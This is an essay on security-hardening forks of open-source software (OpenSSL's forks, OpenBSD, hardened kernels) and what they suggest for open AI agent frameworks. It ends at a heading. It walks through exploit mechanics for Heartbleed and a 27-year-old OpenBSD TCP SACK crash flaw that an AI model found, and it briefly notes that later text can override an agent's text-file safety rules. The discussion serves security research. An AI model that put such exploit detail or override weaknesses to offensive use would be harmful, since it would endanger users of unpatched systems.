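# Security-hardening forks of open-source software and what they predict for open AI agent frameworks

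## What forks are and how a fork can make software safer

A fork is a separately developed version of a program that starts from a copy of its code. Open-source licences let anyone copy a program's code, change it and publish the result, so a group that distrusts how a project handles security can start its own version without asking permission. Programmers call the original project upstream and any project that takes code from it downstream. Each has its own maintainers, the people with the authority and duty to accept changes and release fixes.

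The maintainers of a fork can make changes without the original project's approval. They can delete old features that few people use but attackers can reach, add defences that the original project rejected as too slow or too disruptive, and accept fixes that it left unanswered. They must also fix any flaws later found in the code the two programs still share, which is most of it. Any security fork therefore raises two questions: whether it makes users safer or only splits a small pool of programmers between two projects, and who will still be fixing the code five years later.

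### Kinds of fork

Before the code-hosting site GitHub opened in 2008, forking nearly always meant creating what *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) calls a hard fork, which is a version that its makers intend to live on as a separate product with its own maintainers and users. LibreSSL is a hard fork that developers of the OpenBSD operating system split from the OpenSSL encryption library after the Heartbleed bug of 2014. Such a split was a serious act, and the computer scientist David Wheeler, quoted in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024), likened it to a parliamentary vote of no confidence.

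GitHub gave the word "fork" a second, more ordinary meaning. In a social fork, a programmer might copy a library on the site, correct one function and ask the maintainers to add the correction to the original. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) describes how the word's meaning changed from a split that communities tried to avoid to the technical act of duplicating a project's history.

The two kinds of fork overlap. More than half of the 18 maintainers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed had begun with a social fork and split from the original project only when they met obstacles, commonly upstream maintainers who ignored or rejected their changes. A fork that becomes a product this way can have users before anyone has decided who will watch upstream for security fixes. The motive for a split is also a poor predictor of the fork's later security. Zhou and colleagues describe OpenBSD, which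 is known for its security, as the classic example of a fork over personal differences.

People can also make a program safer without taking over all of it, by using a patch set, a reimplementation or a wrapper. A patch set is a group of changes that developers maintain separately from the program and reapply to each new version, as with grsecurity, a collection of defences for the Linux kernel. A reimplementation is a new program that does the same job without copying the original code, such as sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo, the Unix command that runs other commands with administrator rights. A wrapper leaves the program unchanged and runs it inside a restricted environment, as Nvidia's NemoClaw does for an AI agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning behind such designs: retrofitting security into an existing agent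 is difficult and error-prone, while an agent with fewer features is less useful.

### How a fix crosses from one copy to another

These distinctions matter most when upstream developers fix a flaw. A fix is usually a short list of lines to delete and add in particular files. Git, which most projects use to record their history, stores each change as a commit and can apply that commit to another copy of the code as long as the surrounding lines still match.

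Upstream's security fixes usually apply unchanged to a social fork or a young hard fork, and applying one takes a single command. In a hard fork that diverged years ago, functions have been renamed and files moved, so a maintainer has to write a backport, a version of the fix adapted to the fork's code, and then check that it closes the hole there too. A patch set gets the fix with upstream's next version, but its own changes may no longer fit that version, and users have to wait while its maintainers rework them. The maintainer of a wrapper can put the new release inside it, usually with little adjustment. A reimplementation shares no code with the original, so the fix can't be copied into it. It also lacks most of the original's coding errors, but it can have the same mistakes in a shared protocol, and its new code introduces other errors.

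*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,040 pairings of a popular fork with a serious vulnerability whose fix the fork seemed to lack. In 43 per cent of them, at least one file that the fix had changed no longer existed in the fork, and the researchers set those pairings aside as probably harmless. The check is crude, since a fork can lose one of the files and keep the faulty one. Still, it shows how divergence can make a fork safer, because deleting a file removes its flaws, or less safe, because the next fix may not apply to a file the fork has rewritten.

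### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability starts as an ordinary mistake in a commit and may remain in the code for years. One in QEMU, a program that emulates a whole computer in software, dates back to the first commit in the project's Git history. It is listed as CVE-2019-13164 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* describes for maintainers the steps between the discovery of such a mistake and its repair on a user's machine. The finder reports the flaw in private. The maintainers acknowledge the report within a day or two, confirm the flaw and agree with the finder on an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. During the embargo they write and test a fix in private, reserve a CVE number and, if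 large distributors or cloud companies depend on the program, warn them in advance. They then publish the fixed release and a notice describing the flaw on the same day. Embargoes vary in length. Google works to a 90-day deadline, while CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates such reports, publishes after 45 days with few exceptions, even if no fix exists.

Installing a fix is a separate step from producing it, so CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* distinguishes "fix ready" from "fix deployed". The operator of a hosted service can deploy a fix without telling anybody, but when people run the software themselves, the owner of the machine normally has to hear about the fix first. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, in *Windows of Vulnerability*, applied an early life-cycle model to three cases and found that systems often stayed vulnerable long after a fix was available.

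The steps do not always come in this order. In October 2026, six Linux flaws became public, including one that had a working exploit for full administrator rights before any fix had been merged (Mascellino, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, 2026).

Even when everything goes to plan, publishing a fix endangers anyone who is slow to apply it. Attackers can usually work out the attack by comparing the old code with the new, and OpenSSF estimates that withholding the details delays them by a few days at most. Once the fix is public, every copy without it has a one-day vulnerability, meaning a publicly known flaw that has been fixed elsewhere but remains in that copy. The time between upstream's fix and the copy's own is the patch lag.

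### Where a fork drops out of the chain

Only a small group of projects gets advance warning of security flaws. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules for two private mailing lists on which distributors of Linux and other Unix-like systems learn of flaws up to 14 days before they become public. An applicant must show at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, and a distribution that is only downstream of another must make a convincing case for an exception. A new security fork of a Linux distribution therefore could not join in its first year, and a fork of an encryption library could not join at all, because the lists admit only operating systems. Members agree to consider which projects outside the lists to warn, so a fork may still learn of a flaw early.

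Public vulnerability notices may also fail to cover the fork. PANDA, a hard fork of QEMU for analysing how programs behave, developed separately for more than a decade and rarely took in QEMU's changes. Lefeuvre and colleagues use it to show how a fork can remain unpatched, in this case for CVE-2019-13164, without any database flagging it. OSV, a large public vulnerability database, examines only the repository named in a vulnerability notice. The commits that PANDA's developers added after the split do not exist in QEMU's repository, so a query about PANDA's current version returns no vulnerabilities.

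Someone also has to bring upstream's changes into the fork. Several fork owners told Zhou and colleagues that they were interested in these changes but found monitoring them onerous, and that large changes were hard to merge once the code had diverged. In the study's data, only 1,889 of the 14,254 hard forks that split from a live project, about 13 per cent, had ever merged upstream's later work. A maintainer who copies a fix in as a new commit leaves no merge to count, so the true share must be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to be reassuring.

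AI has shortened the time available for all this. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes embargoes less effective and fast releases more urgent. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes Linux kernel rules that now require reporters to treat any bug they find with AI help as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same one within a day. The fix goes to the open mailing lists, but the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) goes only to the maintainers.

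This should both help and hurt forks. Their maintainers can see such a fix as soon as the large distributors do, because no privileged list receives it first, but attackers can see it then too. The commit message also leaves out how to exploit the bug, which makes it harder for a volunteer skimming kernel commits to spot the ones that matter to security.

### What people can copy in agent frameworks and open-weight models

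An agent framework is software that lets a language model use tools, files and accounts to carry out tasks. The framework sends the model a request with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, such as reading a file or sending an email. The framework executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, repeating this until the task is done. An open framework such as OpenClaw is ordinary code that anyone can fork. People can also copy and edit the plain text files that hold the agent's standing instructions, as well as its skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that extend what the agent can do. Safety rules in the text files are weak protection, as Pirch and colleagues point out, because they work only if the model follows them and later text can override them. The language model often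 runs on another company's servers, where the fork's maintainers cannot change it. A flaw can also do the user more harm than a flaw in most programs, since the agent may hold account credentials and have access to private files.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are a very large collection of numbers, often released without the data or the code that produced them. People can make a derived model by training the original further on their own examples, merging it with another model or compressing it to fit a smaller machine. A derived model resembles a hard fork, except that its flaws are not located in particular lines that a short, readable fix could correct. If the original developer retrains the model to resist some attack, the makers of derived models have no dependable way to isolate that change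 and apply it to their own versions. They generally have to repeat their modifications on the new weights.

### Four tests of whether a fork helped

A fork can meet one standard and fail another, so LibreSSL, the hardened kernels and the OpenClaw variants each need to be judged by four separate standards.

The most obvious question is whether the fork has fewer or milder flaws than the original. CVE counts are an unreliable guide because they depend on how many people are looking, and vulnerability databases track only the major forks. A little-known fork may have a clean record because nobody has examined it. A better test is to follow the vulnerabilities later found in the original and check how many the fork also had, and whether its added defences would have limited the harm from those it shared.

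A fork's safety also depends on whether fixes reach it promptly. A fork with excellent defences at its first release can be missing fixes two years later. When Lefeuvre and colleagues wrote to maintainers about missing fixes, the maintainers of Sony's community kernel for Xperia phones fixed their fork within days. In most of the 13 replies, however, maintainers accepted that their fork was vulnerable but said they lacked the resources to deal with it.

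For a fork to make software safer, enough users also have to move to it. A fork protects only the people who run it, and one with few users will have few volunteers to fix it and few outsiders to report its bugs. Those who stay with the original may gain nothing from the fork's fixes. Zhou and colleagues cite Marlin, a program that controls 3D printers, whose maintainers fixed one problem two years after the developers of its hard fork Ultimaker had.

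Finally, a fork may push the original project to improve, which can help users even if the fork dies. When a group split libc from glibc, the library of basic functions that most Linux programs depend on, glibc's maintainers invested in improvements to win users back, and the fork died. That dispute was not mainly about security, but a security fork would create the same pressure. Sometimes the threat of a fork is enough to make project leaders respond to a complaint. It is hard to prove that a fork caused an improvement, because a scandal bad enough to set off a fork can also bring the original project new money and attention, and the project might have improved without a rival.

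## LibreSSL, BoringSSL and OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library of encryption code that other programs use to make private connections over the internet through the TLS protocol. On 7 April 2014 its developers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. By July there were two forks: LibreSSL, which OpenBSD's developers meant as a safer replacement, and BoringSSL, which Google made for its own products. Meanwhile the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source projects, paid for repairs to the original. All three libraries are still in use, so the results of forking can be compared with the results of repair.

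### A length that nobody checked

TLS has an optional "heartbeat" message, which lets one computer confirm that the other is still connected. The sender transmits a short piece of data and a number giving its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. In OpenSSL 1.0.1, which came out in March 2012, an attack went like this:

1. The attacker sends a heartbeat with one byte of data but gives its length as 65,000 bytes.
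2. The server puts the message in memory, beside whatever happens to be there already.
3. OpenSSL's code sets aside room for a 65,000-byte reply and copies that many bytes into it, starting from the attacker's one byte. It never compares the stated length with the size of the message that arrived.
4. The server sends the reply, nearly all of which is neighbouring memory.

The leaked memory could hold passwords or the server's private key, and the attacker could repeat the request at will. The OpenBSD developer Ted Unangst explained in *heartbleed vs malloc.conf*, a post on the blog flak, that the reply always fitted the space set aside for it. The flaw was that OpenSSL read past the end of the incoming message. The fix added a check that discards any heartbeat whose stated length exceeds what arrived. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an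 estimate that the flaw exposed between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites that used TLS.

### Why the OpenBSD developers forked

*LibreSSL at BSDCan*, a set of notes on a May 2014 conference talk by LibreSSL co-founder Bob Beck, reports him saying that the final straw was OpenSSL's replacement for malloc, the standard function that gives a program memory, rather than Heartbleed. OpenSSL kept a private list of buffers it had finished with and reused the latest one first, so the operating system never got that memory back.

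OpenSSL's private list of freed buffers disabled a defence that OpenBSD already had. OpenBSD's malloc can overwrite freed memory with junk, which would have left a Heartbleed attacker with meaningless bytes, but it couldn't overwrite memory that OpenSSL had never returned. Tools for catching memory errors missed bugs for the same reason. When Unangst switched the private list off, OpenSSL stopped working. flak's *analysis of openssl freelist reuse* traces the failure to a bug that could go unnoticed only because of the way the list recycled buffers. Someone had reported the allocator problem to OpenSSL four years before Beck's talk, and the report was still open.

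Programmers disagreed about how much the allocator had to do with Heartbleed. Reinhold (2014) read the code and concluded in *Heartbleed and malloc* that the heartbeat function took its memory from the ordinary malloc. A day later, in the same discussion, Dukhovni (2014) answered that the OpenBSD critics still had a point, because OpenSSL's pool left the plaintext of earlier packets in freed memory and an attacker could retrieve fragments of email from an unpatched mail server. Both may be right if the memory for the heartbeat reply came from malloc and the received packets were in the pool.

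Beck's account of the motive is believable, though the developers started the fork in the same month as Heartbleed, and McConachie (2014), in *Heartbleed, LibreSSL, and the Importance of Implementation Diversity*, found it hard to imagine that the flaw had not been an important impetus. The allocator and the neglected report do explain why the developers chose to fork OpenSSL rather than just patch it. A few lines of code could repair the missing check, but leaving a serious report unanswered for four years was a management problem, and OpenSSL had very little management. Walden describes a library with no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations, almost 1,500 open issues and no policy for handling vulnerabilities.

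### What each fork removed

LibreSSL's developers began by removing the obsolete SSLv2 protocol, the allocator's debugging code, code for the Kerberos login system, and support for VMS and 16-bit Windows. They also removed the mode that OpenSSL needed for FIPS, the American government's certification of encryption software, because it intruded on so much of the code. OpenSSL had supplemented its source of random numbers with data such as the time of day and the user's private key. LibreSSL relied on the operating system for randomness and did not simulate it if the system had none.

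LibreSSL's developers kept OpenSSL's interface, the set of functions that other programs call, so that programs written for OpenSSL would work with LibreSSL unchanged. Programs could therefore still call some dangerous functions, but those functions no longer did anything. The developers tested each change against OpenBSD's collection of third-party software, since nobody knew which programs called which functions. They also kept ciphers that some governments require, reasoning that people who had to use them were better off with a clean version.

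Google built BoringSSL for a narrower set of uses, the Chromium browser and Android, and advised outsiders not to use it. Because Google's engineers didn't have to support unknown users, they could delete anything those products did not need and rewrite more of the rest. Amazon later built its own fork, AWS-LC, from BoringSSL and OpenSSL code for its cloud services and their customers.

Relying on the operating system caused problems for LibreSSL outside OpenBSD. Within days of the first portable release in July 2014, critics objected that its random numbers could be unsafe on Linux. One critic, Ayer (2014), partly agreed with LibreSSL's developers that the underlying fault was in Linux, but argued that a portable library has to make up for such faults, as OpenSSL did.

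### How many flaws the forks inherited

The best measurement of whether all this deletion helped comes from Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*. They treated the two forks as a natural experiment. On the day of Heartbleed OpenSSL contained 269,179 lines of C and C++, leaving out comments, blank lines and header files. By the end of June LibreSSL's developers had removed roughly 60,000 of them and BoringSSL's roughly 180,000. (Beck's own figure for LibreSSL, 90,000 by mid-May, is higher, probably because it counts lines that the researchers excluded.)

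The researchers then collected the 59 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that were already in the code at the split but that nobody discovered until after 11 July 2014, by which time both forks had been released. For each one, they searched the forks' commit messages, mailing lists and bug trackers to learn whether each fork had the flaw on that date. About a third did not appear in any of those records, so for those they compared the source code.

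| | OpenSSL | LibreSSL | BoringSSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the code removed | – | 22% | 70% |
| Later-discovered flaws present at the split | 59 | 44 | 35 |
| CVEs in the US national database, 2010–2020 | 153 | 6 | 1 |
| Average complexity score | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

LibreSSL avoided 15 of the 59 flaws and BoringSSL avoided 24. The official database lists only six CVEs for LibreSSL over eleven years, although the library had at least 44 flaws in July 2014 alone. Comparing those six CVEs with OpenSSL's 153 makes LibreSSL look 25 times safer, which greatly overstates the difference.

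Blessing and colleagues conclude that removing code removes vulnerabilities, in a "linear correspondence". The causal claim is sound for each flaw that a fork avoided because its developers had deleted the faulty code. The claim of linearity is based on two forks that don't fit it well. BoringSSL's developers deleted three times as much code as LibreSSL's but avoided only 1.6 times as many flaws. A likely reason is that much of the code Google removed was obscure, and few researchers look for bugs in ciphers that hardly anyone uses.

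The count also covers only inherited flaws, so it omits any that the forks' developers introduced, such as a weakness in LibreSSL's random number generator. It excludes flaws discovered between April and July 2014, and it gives a flaw that causes a trivial crash the same weight as one that lets an attacker steal a key. It does not measure whether OpenBSD's defences would have weakened an attack on a flaw that LibreSSL shared. Because far more people were searching for flaws in OpenSSL than in either fork, the sample consists of the flaws that those people happened to find.

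Deleting code also brought only a one-time gain. All three libraries grew between 2014 and 2020, and by 2020 LibreSSL was about as large as OpenSSL had been at the time of Heartbleed. The same researchers estimate that OpenSSL gained about one CVE for every thousand lines its developers added. At that rate, LibreSSL's regrowth would have added about 60 flaws, though its developers may well have been more careful than OpenSSL's.

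### How OpenSSL recovered

OpenSSL changed more in the two years after Heartbleed than in the previous ten. The Linux Foundation's new Core Infrastructure Initiative paid for a code audit and two full-time developers, and donations paid for two more. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. They met in person for the first time that year and drafted a security policy, a release schedule and a style guide. From July 2014, every change needed approval from a core member.

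Walden measured the effect of a large clean-up of OpenSSL that began in February 2015. For each of several properties of the code, he fitted one straight line to the 25 months before that date and another to the 25 months after it, and took the jump between the lines as the estimated effect. The code shrank by 12,260 statements, or 10.8 per cent, as the developers dropped obsolete platforms and SSLv2, much as the forks had. The deepest nesting of conditions fell from 13 levels to 7, but the team reformatted the whole library in the same month, so part of the drop may reflect layout. Walden chose the dividing month partly by looking for a jump in the graphs, which makes the statistical results look stronger than they should, but the project's own announcements date the clean-up to the same month.

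Activity on OpenSSL rose immediately after Heartbleed, from about 46 commits a month to about 169. Only 51 people had contributed code in the sixteen years before Heartbleed, compared with 554 in the next five and a half years, though 331 of those 554 made a single commit. The number of automated tests rose from 42 in version 1.0.1 to 152 in version 1.1.1, and the team adopted fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed data to find bugs.

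People reported four vulnerabilities a year in OpenSSL before Heartbleed, about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, and seven a year from 2017 to 2019, by which time the average severity had fallen from 5.6 to 4.2 on a ten-point scale. Only five of the 91 flaws reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. Developers and outsiders were finding and fixing old mistakes, and the earlier figure had been low mostly because few people were looking.

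It is hard to credit the forks with much of this. On 9 June 2014, before either fork had made its first release, McConachie reported that the Linux Foundation had agreed to pay for the audit and the two developers. LibreSSL's public criticism may have added to the embarrassment, but Heartbleed was already embarrassing enough. The money went to OpenSSL, while the OpenBSD Foundation, which had also asked the Linux Foundation for help, had no commitment when Beck spoke in May.

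Even so, the users who gained most from the events of 2014 were those who did nothing except install OpenSSL's updates.

### Why Linux distributions went back to OpenSSL

Some Linux distributions adopted LibreSSL early. Alpine Linux, a small distribution popular for cloud servers, made it the default in 2016, and Void Linux and Gentoo also supported it. Alpine returned to OpenSSL in 2019, and Gentoo and Void did the same in 2021. Python 3.10, released that autumn, dropped support for LibreSSL in its standard library.

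These reversals stemmed from compatibility problems, and none followed a security failure in LibreSSL. OpenSSL's developers deliberately broke compatibility with earlier versions in OpenSSL 1.1.0, released in August 2016, to improve the interface's design. Application programmers rewrote their code to use the new functions, which LibreSSL lacked until its own developers wrote equivalents. From then on, LibreSSL's developers were copying an interface that OpenSSL controlled and kept changing, and distributors had to patch programs that used functions LibreSSL didn't yet have.

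A contributor who had written many such patches for FreeBSD said in a 2021 forum thread, *Slouching towards a cryptography monoculture*, that in their experience LibreSSL had never been the drop-in replacement its developers promised, and that distributors could not keep spending days making everything build with it. Others in the thread suspected OpenSSL of changing its interface on purpose to break compatibility with LibreSSL. That is possible, but the old design needed replacing anyway. The FreeBSD contributor also noted that no neutral standard exists for how programs should call an encryption library, so the interface of the most widely used library becomes the standard by default.

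Compatibility still creates work for LibreSSL's developers. In March 2025 OpenBSD restored a function it had removed, because a plug-in for an e-book manager needed it. LibreSSL 4.3.2, released in May 2026, added a behaviour that tools connecting other programming languages to the library had come to rely on, even though the release notes describe it as incorrect. BoringSSL avoided the problem by never promising compatibility to outsiders.

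Outside OpenBSD, most people who have LibreSSL probably don't know it. Apple supplies it with macOS, and a slide in Ericson's *State of the OpenSSL community* shows a computer's built-in command reporting LibreSSL 3.3.6 in 2025. By then, LibreSSL's maintainers were issuing fixes for versions 4.0 and 4.1. Apple can backport fixes without changing the version number, but its customers can't easily tell whether it has.

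### A new complaint about OpenSSL

By January 2026, some of the programmers who depend on OpenSSL had turned against it again. Paul Kehrer and Alex Gaynor maintain pyca/cryptography, a widely used encryption package for Python. In *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography* (2026), they divide OpenSSL's history into three periods: neglect before Heartbleed, real progress after it, and decline since OpenSSL 3 came out in 2021.

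Kehrer and Gaynor report that loading one common kind of public key became five to eight times slower in OpenSSL 3, and after later improvements it still takes three times as long as before. One post-quantum operation takes 37 lines of code with OpenSSL, including six calls that can fail, compared with 19 lines and three such calls with BoringSSL. OpenSSL's automated tests caught a serious memory flaw in version 3.0.4, but the flaw caused crashes only on certain processors, and the developers apparently dismissed the failures as noise. Kehrer and Gaynor say that BoringSSL, AWS-LC and LibreSSL avoided these design choices, and that BoringSSL and AWS-LC now include code that is mathematically proven correct.

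They reject lack of money as the explanation, because OpenSSL's two organisations, by their account, employ more engineers than work full time on either BoringSSL or LibreSSL. Volunteers still matter too. OpenSSL (2025) credited individual contributors with 41 per cent of the commits to version 3.6 up to July of that year. Funding revived OpenSSL in 2014, when nobody had time to answer bug reports, but it evidently didn't guarantee good design later.

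Other users share the complaint about speed. In *This was inevitably going to happen*, a comment on the statement, wtarreau (2026) objects to the load that OpenSSL puts on memory allocation. Feisty Duck's *OpenSSL Performance Still Under Scrutiny* is less critical and judges that version 3.5 has roughly caught up with the older 1.1.1.

Kehrer and Gaynor have decided that new features in their package no longer have to work with OpenSSL, and they are looking into bundling the package with a fork instead. If the switch works, they will consider dropping support for OpenSSL. The distributions made what looks like the opposite choice in 2021, but switching is harder for a distributor, which has to keep thousands of other people's programs working. Kehrer and Gaynor have only one package to adapt, and its users never call the underlying library directly.

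### The flaws that AI found

AI tools have since searched all of these libraries far more thoroughly than human volunteers did. AISLE, a security company, runs an AI system that looks for flaws in code. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) relays the company's account that the system discovered all twelve flaws in OpenSSL's 27 January 2026 release and 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (2026) reports that it also discovered five of the seven flaws in the 7 April release.

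LibreSSL shared some of these flaws. On 30 September 2025, busterb (2025) announced a fix for one of them in *LibreSSL 4.0.1, 4.1.1 released*, a faulty length check that could overwrite four bytes of memory. At least two of the January flaws were in LibreSSL's code for reading PKCS#12 files, which store keys and certificates, and at least two of the April flaws also affected LibreSSL. The two January flaws probably date from before LibreSSL split from OpenSSL. Blessing and colleagues had found no inherited flaws discovered after 2016, so their total of 59 now looks like the number people could find with the methods of the time.

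OpenBSD's developers fixed both PKCS#12 flaws on the afternoon that OpenSSL published its advisory. One of the fixes came to LibreSSL through OpenSSL because its author, Bob Beck, had moved from LibreSSL to OpenSSL. The OpenSSL Conference (2025) lists him as an engineer at the OpenSSL Corporation who previously worked at Google, where his work included BoringSSL. So few people can do this work that one of them has worked on all three projects. This makes it easier to share fixes, but it also means that the three projects compete for the same few experts.

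LibreSSL's developers could not have matched that speed without OpenSSL's cooperation, and they still depend on its timetable. One of them complained that OpenSSL had held the report of an April flaw since 8 January.

Forks whose maintainers add features slowly avoid the mistakes that come with those features, and LibreSSL escaped other OpenSSL flaws this way. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-12832-1* includes a January flaw with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. A malformed encrypted message could overwrite memory before OpenSSL checked the sender's key. The flaw affects OpenSSL 3.0 and later but not 1.1.1 or 1.0.2, so LibreSSL, which split from version 1.0.1g, can't have inherited it. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* records eight flaws for November 2026, all of low severity. Six are absent from the older 3.0, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 lines, and three of those six are in OpenSSL's code for QUIC, a newer protocol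 for fast connections.

But the forks' developers also introduce flaws. LibreSSL 4.3.2 fixed an error in its certificate checker that let a malicious server overwrite four bytes of a client's memory if the client had set one limit to its highest permitted value. The security firm Calif.io found the error using Anthropic's Claude model. AWS (2026) disclosed three flaws in AWS-LC in March 2026, two of which let attackers bypass checks on signed data. AISLE's *CVE-2026-3336* lists 1.41.0 as the first version affected by one of them, so Amazon's engineers introduced it well after splitting from BoringSSL. BoringSSL's record is harder to judge because its flaws seldom receive a CVE.

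LibreSSL and BoringSSL probably made their users somewhat safer, mainly by having less code. The advantage is much smaller than the CVE counts suggest, and it lasts only while their maintainers keep up with OpenSSL's fixes and find the bugs in their own code.

### Which library had post-quantum encryption first

The forks' smaller teams and narrower aims also affected how soon users got new defences. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption now in use, so the American standards agency NIST published three replacements in August 2024. ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, is the most urgent because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it years later.

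OpenSSL 3.5, released on 8 April 2025, supported all three standards (OpenSSL, 2025). LibreSSL 4.2.0 gave programmers a first, undocumented interface to ML-KEM in October 2025. LibreSSL added support for ML-KEM in TLS connections only in the 4.3 series, whose first stable release came on 25 May 2026, more than a year after OpenSSL 3.5. BoringSSL had ML-KEM by January 2026, when Kehrer and Gaynor compared its code with OpenSSL's.

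They plan to offer ML-KEM to Python programmers only through the forks because they find OpenSSL's version too awkward to use. Most Linux users will still get ML-KEM from OpenSSL. Debian 13, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and Ubuntu 26.04 all chose OpenSSL 3.5 for their move to post-quantum encryption.

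## Hardened kernels, operating systems and phone systems

An operating system is much larger than an encryption library. In 1998 OpenBSD, including its graphics system and web server, already had about ten million lines of code, nearly 40 times as many as OpenSSL had at the time of Heartbleed. Few groups can maintain that much code, so most people who want a safer operating system change only part of one. They may keep a patch set, persuade the original developers to accept their changes, or build a product on another company's releases.

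| Approach | Example | Work that never ends | Who can cut it short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fork | OpenBSD | Maintaining every driver, tool and fix | Its own developers |
| Patch set | PaX and grsecurity | Refitting the changes to each new kernel | The few people who write it |
| Upstreaming | Kernel Self-Protection Project | Winning over the kernel's maintainers, one change at a time | Those maintainers |
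| Downstream product | GrapheneOS | Porting the changes to each Android release and each phone | Google and the phone makers |

### OpenBSD and OpenSSH

Theo de Raadt started OpenBSD from NetBSD's code in 1995, after NetBSD's other leaders had shut him out of their core team. The first release came out in late 1996. Over the next year or so, the developers audited the system for security flaws and fixed many without announcing them. They later added defences that limit the harm from flaws they had missed, such as placing data at random locations in memory.

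Most people who benefit from OpenBSD do so by using OpenSSH on other operating systems. OpenSSH is the OpenBSD developers' version of SSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Tatu Ylönen wrote the original SSH in 1995 and founded a company that released later versions under more restrictive licences. In 1999 the OpenBSD developers took code descended from an early, freely licensed release, repaired it and shipped it with OpenBSD 2.6. A second team adapted it for Linux and other systems. By the mid-2000s OpenSSH ran on most SSH servers.

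LibreSSL never displaced OpenSSL the way OpenSSH, from the same developers, displaced the original SSH, because the developers had to keep copying OpenSSL's interface. SSH programs mostly interact through a network protocol, so an administrator can replace one without changing the rest of the system. The original SSH's licence also gave distributors a reason unrelated to security to leave it.

### Whether OpenBSD's flaws declined with age

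In 2006 Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested whether OpenBSD's developers were running out of flaws to find. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the source code to find when each had entered the system. Of these, 87 (62 per cent) were already in version 2.3, the earliest version they studied. Since 61 per cent of the lines in the last version they studied had not changed since version 2.3, old code didn't seem to be worse than new code.

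Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. An earlier study by Eric Rescorla had found no such decline in Windows NT, Solaris or FreeBSD, though with less precise data. The decline in OpenBSD was slow. Half of the old flaws eventually reported had survived at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3. According to a statistical model fitted to the dates, about two-thirds of the old flaws had been found, which would leave some 40 in the code.

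Nobody knows how many people were looking for flaws each year, so a loss of interest among researchers could have produced the same decline. Ozment and Schechter also counted each bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one flaw, which may make the decline look steeper than it was. Their count is unfair to OpenBSD because it leaves out defences that make a flaw harder to exploit.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020, covering 263 flaws. Known flaws per line of code fell in almost every release, but the rate in newly written code rose and fell without a clear trend. OpenBSD therefore seems to have improved because its developers kept removing old mistakes rather than making fewer new ones. The latest releases also look better than they are, since people have had less time to find their flaws.

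Both studies support the case for patient maintenance. Neither included NetBSD, so they can't show that OpenBSD's users are safer than they would have been if de Raadt had stayed with NetBSD.

### The flaw that an AI model found in 2026

OpenBSD's developers added a feature called SACK to their networking code in 1998, and a flaw in it went unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded to connections over TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found it in 2026.

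TCP numbers every byte that it sends. With SACK, the receiving computer can report exactly which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sending computer keeps a list of the gaps, or "holes". The attack combined three weaknesses:

1. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not its start.
2. If one report closed the only hole in the list and also revealed a new one, the kernel tried to attach the new hole to an entry that it had just deleted. That crashed the machine.
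3. Both things should never happen together, because the start of the range would have to be below the hole and above every byte reported so far. But TCP's 32-bit numbers wrap around to zero, and OpenBSD compared them by subtracting one from the other. A start about two billion away from the real data made both comparisons come out true.

The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

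Security-minded reviewers had read OpenBSD's code carefully for decades without finding the most serious flaw that the model found there, but that flaw allowed only a crash. On FreeBSD, a related system, the same model wrote an attack that gave a stranger on the network full administrator rights. One flaw in each system is too little evidence to rank them, but the difference is what one would expect if OpenBSD's audits had removed the worst mistakes.

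The estimate of 40 remaining flaws from 2005 assumed that people would keep searching in much the same way. A volunteer project now has to fix the flaws that machines can find, and anyone with $20,000 can pay for a machine search.

### What PaX and grsecurity added to Linux

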